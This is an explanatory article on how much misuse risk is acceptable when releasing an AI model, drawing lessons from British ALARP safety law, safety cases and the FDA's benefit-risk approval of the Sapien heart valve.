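# Deciding how much misuse risk is acceptable when an AI model is released: lessons from medical devices and the ALARP principle

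## What residual misuse risk is

A company that has trained a capable AI model has to decide whether to release it to the public, restrict it to certain users, or hold it back. It will usually have built safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but these work most of the time, not always. Residual misuse risk is the chance that someone will get past the safeguards and do serious harm, combined with how bad that harm would be.

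Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced the choice several times in 2026. In April, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public, and within days the US government ordered restrictions on it. In November it paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) because its tools for catching misuse were "not yet at the standard" such models require, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, reports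 that multiple developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse based on their own tests.

Releasing a model always means accepting some risk. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

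### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to people or damage to the things they depend on. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as an AI model's ability to break into computers. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that mature safety-critical industries measure risk both before any protective measures (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). These industries then compare the residual risk with a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding whether to accept a risk. The criterion may be a number or a duty, such as the British requirement to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Organisations set it in advance because, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, people who already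 want to go ahead can talk themselves into accepting almost any level of risk.

An invented example shows how the terms fit together. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a certain model to break into the computers of small firms, that 5% of those who get its help succeed, and that each break-in costs the victim £200,000. Without safeguards the expected harm, which is the inherent risk, comes to

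1,000 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £10 million a year.

The developer now adds safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts. Fifty people a year still get the model's help, and the residual risk is

50 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £500,000 a year.

If the developer had set its limit at £1 million a year before calculating the risk, it could release the model. It could also reduce the risk by restricting access. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's online service. The multiplier is below 1 when only approved users have access, and it can be above 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, copy and alter. If vetting customers lowered the multiplier to 0.2, the residual risk in the example would fall to £100,000.

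An average like this hides how severe the harm could be. Half a million pounds a year might mean two or three burgled firms or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £500 million disaster, and few people would treat those as the same risk. A limit may therefore set several levels of severity, each with its own permitted likelihood.

### Why misuse differs from accident

An engineer could do much the same arithmetic for a faulty valve. With misuse, the trouble lies in the numbers that go into it.

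Valves fail because of wear, bad materials or bad design, and past failures are a fair guide to future ones. Misuse begins with a person who wants to cause harm. It is hard to learn from any record how many such people there are or how many of them will turn to a given model, especially for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, compares an acceptable residual risk to that of a playground, where the builder cannot stop children falling but can lower the drop and soften the ground. The comparison suits accidents better than misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm will look for the dangers that remain.

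People who intend harm also adapt. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch known weaknesses while attackers look for new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They cite a crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In the invented example, suppose that someone publishes a jailbreak and the share of attempts that the safeguards stop falls from 95% to 80%. Two hundred people a year now get through, and the residual risk rises from £500,000 to £2 million, twice the limit, although the developer has changed nothing. A figure for residual misuse risk therefore goes out of date in a way that a metal fatigue rate does not. Before release, developers employ red teams to attack a model and find its weaknesses, but Bengio and colleagues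 warn that a team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected among the grounds on which a risk may be acceptable, but the people harmed by misuse have almost never given it. A surgeon can explain the odds to a patient who needs a heart valve, and the patient can refuse. The small firms in the example neither bought nor used the model, and they may never have heard of it.

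### The main safeguards

Developers can intervene at several points in a model's life. Before training, they can filter out documents that would teach the model dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better against a whole field of knowledge than against a narrow behaviour. They also report that it is costly and prone to error, partly because the same document may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Developers can then use refusal training, rewarding the model for turning down harmful requests and training it on known attacks.

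Once the model is in service, classifiers can scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe classifiers as very effective at reducing misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain open to some attacks. Access control limits who may use the model, for instance through identity checks or a staged release to small groups. Monitoring means watching for signs of malicious use and closing offenders' accounts. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the research institute GovAI, also includes testing before release, which helps developers choose release conditions and safeguards but doesn't block misuse itself.

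No safeguard stops all misuse, so developers combine several. If one filter misses a tenth of dangerous requests and a second filter, failing independently, misses a tenth of what reaches it, only one dangerous request in a hundred gets past both. Attackers make this estimate unreliable because they will look for a single method that defeats both filters. Open-weight release removes several protections at once because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can no longer easily see what they are doing.

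Stronger safeguards also make a model less useful to honest users. A health official asking about gaps in a country's epidemic defences needs much the same answer that an attacker would want. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes this as a dilemma for developers and governments, who have to reduce misuse without interfering too much with beneficial use.

The risk that remains after a set of safeguards is applied is different from how well each safeguard scores in a test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to estimate the remaining risk from those scores.

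### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Older industries tend to state how much harm they will tolerate. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues note, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds for biological weapons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same practice a year later. Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better a person can carry out a task with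 the model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing the performance of a group given the model with that of a group given only the internet.

Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model is able to do, whereas the likelihood of an attack depends on criminals, police, victims and other factors outside the laboratory. Koessler and colleagues accept this, although they consider limits on risk more principled. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release, and they worry that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advise first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then working out the capability at which a model would exceed it, and relying mainly on that capability threshold in daily decisions.

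Without that first step, nobody can say whether a capability threshold is in the right place. In the invented example, the model always gave the attackers it helped a 5% chance of success, but expected harm ranged from £100,000 to £10 million a year, depending on the safeguards and who had access. The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues compared the published cyber thresholds and found that OpenAI defines its "High" level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They converted such wording into expected harm for cyberattacks, with wide uncertainty, but concluded that the evidence on biological misuse was too thin to support a number.

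Another choice is whether to count absolute risk, which is the total, or marginal risk, which is only what a new model adds to the risk that already exists. If attackers would have done £100,000 of the £500,000 of damage with older tools, the marginal risk is £400,000. The comparison is reasonable in itself, and European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues object to the way AI developers apply it. Some compare a model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's, and a baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady rise in total risk. Suppose the developer in the example releases five models, each adding £400,000 a year to the harm that was possible before. Each is within a £1 million limit on marginal risk, but together they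 raise the yearly harm by £2 million.

### Four questions about any accepted risk

Rules for accepting the residual risk of a product, such as a hip implant or a language model, need to specify who sets the limit, what they weigh against the risk, who bears the risk, and what happens when the judgement proves wrong.

The US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI developers have largely set their own limits. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, since the risk falls on the public. The risk may be weighed against the product's benefits, as in medical regulators' benefit-risk determinations, or against the cost of making the product safer, and somebody must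 decide how to treat uncertainty on both sides. The people who bear the risk may be patients who agreed to it and hope to benefit, or strangers who never agreed to it and have no such hope.

Mistakes are certain to occur, so it matters whether anyone can undo them. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and its assessment stays open to revision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot get the weights back once it has published them.

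## British safety law and the ALARP test

### A death at Marine Colliery

The British rule for accepting residual risk comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay and had no timber supports or lining. A fossilised tree was hidden inside it, and the tree's slippery material did not bind with the surrounding rock.

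Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, mine owners had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless he could prove that doing it was not "reasonably practicable". In a case decided in 1949, the National Coal Board argued that the wall of a roadway in one of its mines had looked strong. If it had to support this roadway, it said, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board because the law required supports only where a roadway needed them, and the Board had never weighed their cost against the danger.

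In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the sacrifice so large that the risk is trivial in comparison. Asquith added that the owner must do this before the accident, so in practice employers have to assess risks in advance.

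The test deliberately favours safety. Suppose a safety barrier costs £150,000 and would prevent £100,000 worth of expected injuries. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under *Edwards* the firm would probably have to install it, because a cost 50% higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that firms must adopt a safety measure unless they can justify ruling it out. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found a similar leaning in negligence cases, where judges who weigh costs against benefits often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately greater than its benefit.

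Parliament used similar words, "so far as is reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects the public as well as employees. HSE treats that phrase and ALARP as the same duty. European medical device law uses different wording, "as far as possible".

### Three regions of risk

The gross disproportion test compares the benefit of the next safety measure with its cost. It sets no limit on total risk, so a very dangerous process could pass if every further improvement cost far more than it was worth. Nuclear power drew attention to this gap. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk from nuclear stations it considered tolerable for workers and the public. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document after a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point.

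The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of a benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. HSE wrote that the final judgement was for "the people who have to bear the risks" as well as for experts.

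HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applies the same scheme to every hazard that HSE regulates. In the top region, called unacceptable, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Few activities fall in this region. One was the use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that regulations banned in 1967. Exposure to it is very hard to control because it turns directly from solid to vapour. In the middle region, called tolerable, an operator may carry on provided the risk is ALARP and the operator reviews it periodically. In the bottom region, called broadly acceptable, HSE doesn't usually press for further measures, although the duty to take reasonably practicable ones still applies.

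HSE designed the scheme to combine three principles that it thought worked badly alone. The first gives everyone a right to some minimum protection, which requires a fixed limit on risk, but enforcing such a limit often means planning for unrealistic worst cases. The second compares costs with benefits, which avoids that problem but would permit any level of risk if the benefits were large enough. The third requires the best available technology regardless of cost, so that, in HSE's example, a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one that makes medicines.

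For risks of death, HSE put numbers on the boundaries.

| Risk of death | Yearly chance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| One member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Any one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

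HSE based these figures mostly on risks that people already ran. In its nuclear document it judged that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, and noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a road accident. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. One in a million was roughly the yearly risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how most people behave.

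The limit for large accidents comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the danger that a group of industrial installations posed to people nearby. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 1992, HSE described that risk as a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. In 2001, it gave the same chance for an accident killing 50 people or more. The two descriptions need not conflict, because casualties can include the injured. Still, the limit rests largely on one political decision about one place. HSE warned that it applied directly only to major industrial sites and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Researchers have since applied it to AI-enabled bioterrorism, which is even further from its original use.

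### Why one person's risk is not enough

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person dies. Societal risk also depends on how many die together. HSE shows it by plotting the number of deaths against the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and now withdrawn, extends the single Canvey point into a line. Along this line, the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises, reaching once in 50,000 years for accidents that kill 500 or more.

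Suppose that 1,000 people live beside a plant, and that an explosion with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 would kill them all. Each resident faces a fifth of the maximum individual risk, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would see no problem. But the limit on societal risk allows an accident of that size only once in 100,000 years, and this explosion is twice as likely.

In practice, the numerical limits on individual risk seldom decide a case. HSE says they "rarely bite", partly because it set them with the hardest activities to control in mind. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate among workers in farming, forestry and related trades was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit. Public feeling can also outweigh the statistics. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for firms that run adventure activities, even though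 the historic risk of death was low.

### How an inspector judges ALARP

Inspectors therefore judge most risks by the ALARP test, which applies in the middle region. They begin with established good practice, meaning the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a given situation. These controls appear in official codes and guidance and in industry standards. Whatever its own risk estimate shows, the operator must adopt them or prove that an alternative works at least as well. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, the operator must fit one even if somebody uses the machine for only a few minutes.

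For most workplaces, the inquiry stops once the operator meets the agreed standard, on the assumption that the people who agreed it had already weighed its cost against the danger. This makes the test far easier to enforce, since an inspector can check for a guard without estimating anyone's chance of injury. It also makes the quality of the decision depend on how recent the standard is. HSE expects operators to keep up with new knowledge and technology, but the best control on the market doesn't automatically become compulsory. If a few firms choose a higher standard, inspectors may not impose it on the rest until HSE has evaluated it, and an old plant may not have to match a new one.

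Good practice may be missing or inadequate, particularly for a new technology. Under HSE's guidance for chemical sites, the operator then answers two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists further measures and must adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous installations, the operator cannot choose a much cheaper but less protective option when a better one is reasonably practicable.

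Engineers and inspectors can often use their judgement to decide whether a risk is ALARP, for instance when a cheap valve would prevent a serious leak. Cost-benefit analysis is for harder cases. HSE does not accept it as the only argument that a risk is ALARP, and a firm may not use it to justify doing less than existing good practice requires.

### The cost-benefit calculation

To compare a safety measure with its cost, HSE puts a money value on preventing a death. In 2001 it used about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. The value reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1 million and could expect one fewer death. In 2008, HSE's guidance for chemical sites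 put the value at about £1.65 million. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, updated the value and the worked examples from its 2019 edition.

The calculation also needs a disproportion factor, the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set this factor, and HSE has no fixed formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Inspectors of hazardous installations use at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region, rising to at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable region.

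For a measure that removes a danger completely, the most that an operator must spend is then

deaths averted × yearly probability × years × value of preventing a fatality × disproportion factor.

If the measure only reduces the probability, the reduction takes the place of the probability in the formula.

HSE's own illustration for new staff is a major explosion capable of killing 150 people. Spending £1 million to prevent it is "obviously proportionate", HSE says, whereas spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously not. The illustration includes no probability, and the answer depends on one. Suppose that the explosion threatens a chemical plant with 25 years left to run, that its yearly chance is 1 in 20,000, and that the £1 million would remove the danger. With the 2008 value, the benefit is

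150 × 1/20,000 × 25 × £1.65 million = about £309,000.

The measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs more than three times as much as it saves. But the yearly chance of an explosion, 1 in 20,000, is close to the societal limit of 1 in 15,000 for 150 deaths, so a factor of 10 is appropriate. The operator must therefore spend up to about £3.1 million, which makes the measure compulsory. If the yearly chance were only one in a million, the benefit would be about £6,200, and the operator would have to spend no more than £62,000 even with a factor of 10. HSE's description of the spending as "obviously" proportionate is therefore correct only when the explosion is not too unlikely.

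This simplified calculation leaves out injuries and the cost of the emergency response, which would raise the benefit. It also gives later years full weight. Discounting them at HSE's effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits would lower the total by about a sixth. The probability matters more than either correction. HSE's inspectors accept that an estimated accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of this explosion were 1 in 200,000, the ceiling would fall to about £309,000 and the firm could lawfully refuse to spend its £1 million. HSE therefore advises firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when using the analysis to reject a measure.

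### The safety case

The mine owner in *Edwards* had to prove its defence after a man had died, but operators in the most hazardous industries must show beforehand that they have reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, in a document called a safety case. Holmes, in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, lists nuclear power, offshore oil and work with genetically modified organisms among the fields where operators must submit detailed plans and a risk assessment to HSE.

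Nuclear licensing shows how this works. An operator needs a licence before it can start building, and inspectors consent to important later steps only when the safety case satisfies them. The operator shuts each reactor down periodically for inspection and needs permission to restart it. To run the plant beyond an agreed period, it has to review the plant's safety again against modern standards. The operator remains responsible throughout. One advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to write a detailed rule for every design, and the firm that knows the plant best has to explain why it is safe.

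That firm also has a reason to overlook awkward possibilities, because it wants permission to operate. When HSE assessed the first safety reports from British chemical sites, it found that a major weakness was their failure to consider unlikely but very severe accidents.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to get through. They misjudged the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. HSE had warned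 in its 1992 nuclear document that an organisation cannot hand responsibility for safe operation to consultants.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case method itself is at fault. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is dangerous. She also says good evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is lacking.

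Defenders of safety cases reply that bad examples show only that safety cases can be done badly. A written argument has to state its assumptions, so critics can challenge them, and a good one addresses the evidence against it. Haddon-Cave agreed with the defenders enough to recommend reforming safety cases instead of abolishing them, with shorter documents written by people who know the equipment. The Nimrod is consistent with both views, because its safety case started from a belief that the aircraft was safe, and the independent adviser who should have challenged it did not. Leveson's point about bias is hard to answer unless someone other than the safety case's author has the expertise and incentive to find fault.

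### Disputes over the numbers

Critics inside the chemical industry say that firms misuse the numerical limits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes mistakes they met as safety consultants. Some companies divide the individual limit by the number of people at risk, though one person's risk stays the same however many others share it. Others use an individual limit for an accident that could kill many people. The limits are also hard to apply because they cover a person's total risk, or a whole site, while engineers usually study one accident at a time. By convention, engineers make the target for each accident ten times stricter, roughly assuming that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar size.

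Firms also set different risk targets within the tolerable region. Stanley and colleagues propose a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for an accident that kills one person at an existing site, and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. They report that targets for similar plants can differ by orders of magnitude, so one plant may lack protection while another pays for equipment it doesn't need. Their evidence comes from professional experience, not a survey, so it shows that these errors occur but not how often.

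HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, to stop employers from keeping each worker's risk low by regularly replacing staff. The societal limit is less firm than it looks. The withdrawn chemical-site guidance calls risks above it "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable, and says that HSE did not force firms to reduce risks that were excessive only on societal grounds.

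### Who counts the cost

The firm that would pay for a safety measure also makes the first estimate of its cost and benefit. If the firm estimates a high cost or a low accident rate, a measure that would otherwise be compulsory can become optional. An inspector may know much less about the plant than the firm does.

HSE doesn't let a firm count the extra cost of a luxury safety measure when a standard one would do, and the firm must subtract any savings, such as less damage to its plant. Whether the firm can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a struggling company owes its workers the same protection as a rich one. A team of inspectors judges the result, and can compare the firm's figures with databases of safety measures and their costs that HSE has commissioned. These rules and checks make it harder for a firm to inflate costs. They do less to stop it from underestimating how often accidents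 will happen, because its engineers may hold most of the data.

The firm's calculation covers reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those that arise from people's behaviour, but only as far as the firm can control them. A railway does not have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The firm also does not have to show that its activity is worth having. In the nuclear case, HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

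### When nobody knows the probability

The formula can't be applied without a credible probability. The harder the likelihood is to estimate, the more HSE relies on the consequences. It takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. That reason may be a similarity to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would happen. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, though it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing.

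Assessors use a credible scenario instead of a probability and ask what controls it would require. Holmes gives the example of genetically modified organisms, where HSE assumed that the work was very risky and demanded strict controls. Similarly, when uncertainty is large, inspectors of hazardous sites expect the operator to adopt any measure that appears reasonable, and they accept a refusal on grounds of cost only if the analysis is robust enough to support it.

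This avoids inventing a number, but somebody still has to choose the scenario. HSE allows anything from the "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the uncertainty. The choice can matter as much as the missing probability would have, because a regulator could justify banning almost anything by assuming a severe enough scenario, but very little by assuming a mild one. HSE offers no formula for choosing and relies on expert review and openness about the assumptions.

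HSE's nuclear inspectors also found it difficult to estimate the risk from human behaviour. At Three Mile Island in the United States, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff disabled several safety devices to carry out a test. Such acts are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable frequency, so HSE had experts judge the strength of the defences against them. It concluded that good design could keep human error and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release by as much as ten times. Most of the operators it had in mind meant well. HSE thought that competent managers could hardly fail to notice a determined attempt to defeat the safety systems.

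## A heart valve that raised the risk of stroke

British safety law mostly compares a risk with the cost of reducing it. Medical regulators compare the risk with the product's benefit to patients, and they may accept a serious harm if the benefit is large enough. In November 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Sapien, an artificial heart valve from Edwards Lifesciences. In the main trial, patients who received the valve had more strokes than those who did not, but they were also much more likely to be alive a year later.

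### The PARTNER trial

The Sapien treats severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. About half of untreated patients die within two years of their first symptoms. The usual remedy is open-heart surgery to replace the valve, but some patients are too ill for it. The Sapien is a replacement valve made of cow tissue on a steel frame. A doctor crimps it onto a balloon, threads it up to the heart through an artery in the groin and inflates the balloon, which presses the new valve into place inside the old one.

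*Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reported the results for 358 such patients in a trial called PARTNER. At least two surgeons had to agree that an operation would carry at least a 50% chance of death within 30 days or of a serious, irreversible condition. The patients were 83 on average, and all gave written consent. A computer randomly assigned half to the valve and half to standard treatment, which usually included stretching the old valve with a balloon without replacing it. Edwards paid for the trial and helped design it, but an independent committee reviewed the serious complications and independent statisticians analysed the data.

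The main measure was death from any cause. The table's figures for blood vessel damage come from Leon and colleagues. The rest come from the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011), which explains the approval.

| Outcome | Sapien (179 patients) | Standard treatment (179 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 9 (5.0%) | 5 (2.8%) |
| Death within a year | 55 (30.7%) | 89 (49.7%) |
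| Stroke within 30 days | 13 (7.3%) | 3 (1.7%) |
| Stroke within a year | 20 (11.2%) | 8 (4.5%) |
| Major blood vessel damage within 30 days | 29 (16.2%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| Return to hospital within a year because of the valve disease or its treatment | 40 (22.3%) | 79 (44.1%) |

Leon and colleagues put the one-year death rates at 30.7% with the valve and 50.7% without it. The second figure is a little higher than the simple count because their method allows for patients who left the trial early, whom the count treats as survivors. The gap of 20 percentage points means that the valve prevented one death in the first year for every five patients who received it.

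Over the year, about 19 fewer patients in every 100 died in the valve group than in the standard-treatment group, and about seven more had a stroke. A patient would have to regard a stroke as nearly three times as bad as death for the extra strokes to offset the lives saved. Some of the strokes were mild. Leon and colleagues counted major strokes separately, and within 30 days these affected 5.0% of the valve group and 1.1% of the standard-treatment group. By the end of the year, 33.0% of the valve group had died or had a major stroke, compared with 51.3% of the standard-treatment group.

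Eleven of the 13 strokes in the first month happened within about five days of the implant. The valve group also had more deaths in that month, but the difference could have been due to chance. A patient who chose the valve therefore accepted a higher immediate risk for a better chance of surviving the year.

### Why the FDA accepted the strokes

The FDA considered the evidence incomplete. It had little information beyond two years, so it could not say how long the valve would last or whether the survival benefit would continue. Patients and doctors knew who had received the valve, which could have influenced their reports of symptoms. Fewer than half of the survivors in either group completed a walking test at one year. The FDA concluded that the valve's overall effect on quality of life was unknown. It also found that about half of the strokes and similar events in the valve group came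 more than 30 days after the procedure, which suggested a continuing risk. But late strokes were hard to compare between the groups because so many patients in the other group had died.

*TAVI—thick on technology but thin on evidence*, a critique of the procedure, transcatheter aortic-valve implantation (TAVI), draws attention to a less favourable result from a small follow-on trial in the same kind of patient. In that trial, 34.3% of the 41 patients assigned to the valve died within a year, against 21.6% of the 49 on standard treatment. That is about 14 deaths against 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. Combining the two trials gives a death rate of roughly 31% with the valve and 44% without it. The death rate is still much lower with the valve, but by about 12 percentage points instead of 19.

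In July 2011 a panel of outside advisers to the FDA voted 7 to 3 that the valve was safe for these patients, 9 to 1 that it was effective, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. So at least two of the three advisers who voted against calling the valve safe still voted that its benefits outweighed its risks.

The FDA agreed with the panel that the benefits outweighed the risks "in this limited patient population". These patients had few alternatives, and the valve reduced deaths substantially. The approval covered only people whom a heart surgeon had found inoperable and whose other illnesses would not prevent them from benefiting. Edwards had to apply separately to sell the valve for another group of high-risk patients, which the FDA (2012) approved in October of the following year.

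By the time of the first approval, doctors had implanted about 7,000 Sapien valves commercially, mostly in Europe. This experience carried less weight than the trial of 358 patients. The European studies had no comparison group treated at the same time, and many of their patients might have been fit enough for surgery, so nobody could tell how they would have fared without the valve.

The FDA required two further studies. For the first, Edwards had to follow the surviving trial patients for up to five years after treatment, checking how well the valves lasted and how the patients felt. For the second, Edwards had to enroll 1,100 new patients, enough to measure strokes and similar events one year after the implant. In that study it also had to track blood vessel damage for five years and find out how quickly surgical teams at 50 hospitals learned the procedure. Edwards agreed to link the results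 to the US government's Medicare records so that researchers could follow patients over the long term. The company also revised the patient leaflet, particularly its account of the stroke risk.

### ISO 14971 step by step

Manufacturers usually weigh a device's benefits and risks before a regulator does. The standard way to do this is ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed the current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), in March 2025. The FDA recognises the standard, and manufacturers can follow it to help meet US design rules.

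The first step is a plan, which includes the manufacturer's criteria for accepting risks. ISO requires these criteria to be objective but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. For example, a company developing a pump to deliver a heart drug in hospital might decide that a pump fault may kill no more than one patient in a million treatments. Another company could choose a different limit and still comply, so a regulator has to assess the criteria as well as whether the device meets them.

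The company then analyses the hazards. It describes the pump's intended use, including the patients, staff and setting, and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. ISO distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. Here the hazard is a motor that can run too fast, the hazardous situation is the motor running too fast while the pump is connected to a patient, and the harm is an overdose.

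Next comes an estimate of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If the motor runs too fast in one treatment out of 1,000, and one in 100 of the resulting overdoses is fatal, the risk of death per treatment is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

This is ten times the company's limit, so the company has to reduce it.

Manufacturers must follow a fixed order when they consider how to control a risk. Trevino, writing for quality auditors, describes the order as safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information for users. For the pump, the best solution would be a motor that physically cannot exceed a safe speed. If that is impossible, a sensor could stop the motor when it runs too fast. A warning in the manual comes last because it works only if a nurse reads and remembers it.

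The Sapien's later history shows why design comes first. Leon and colleagues attributed much of the bleeding and blood vessel damage to the wide tubes that doctors had to push through the leg artery. *Recent advances in aortic valve replacement for aortic stenosis* describes a randomised comparison in inoperable patients, in which a narrower version, the Sapien XT, reduced the rate of major blood vessel damage from 15.2% to 9.5%. Researchers were also testing a protective measure against strokes, a device to shield the brain during the procedure.

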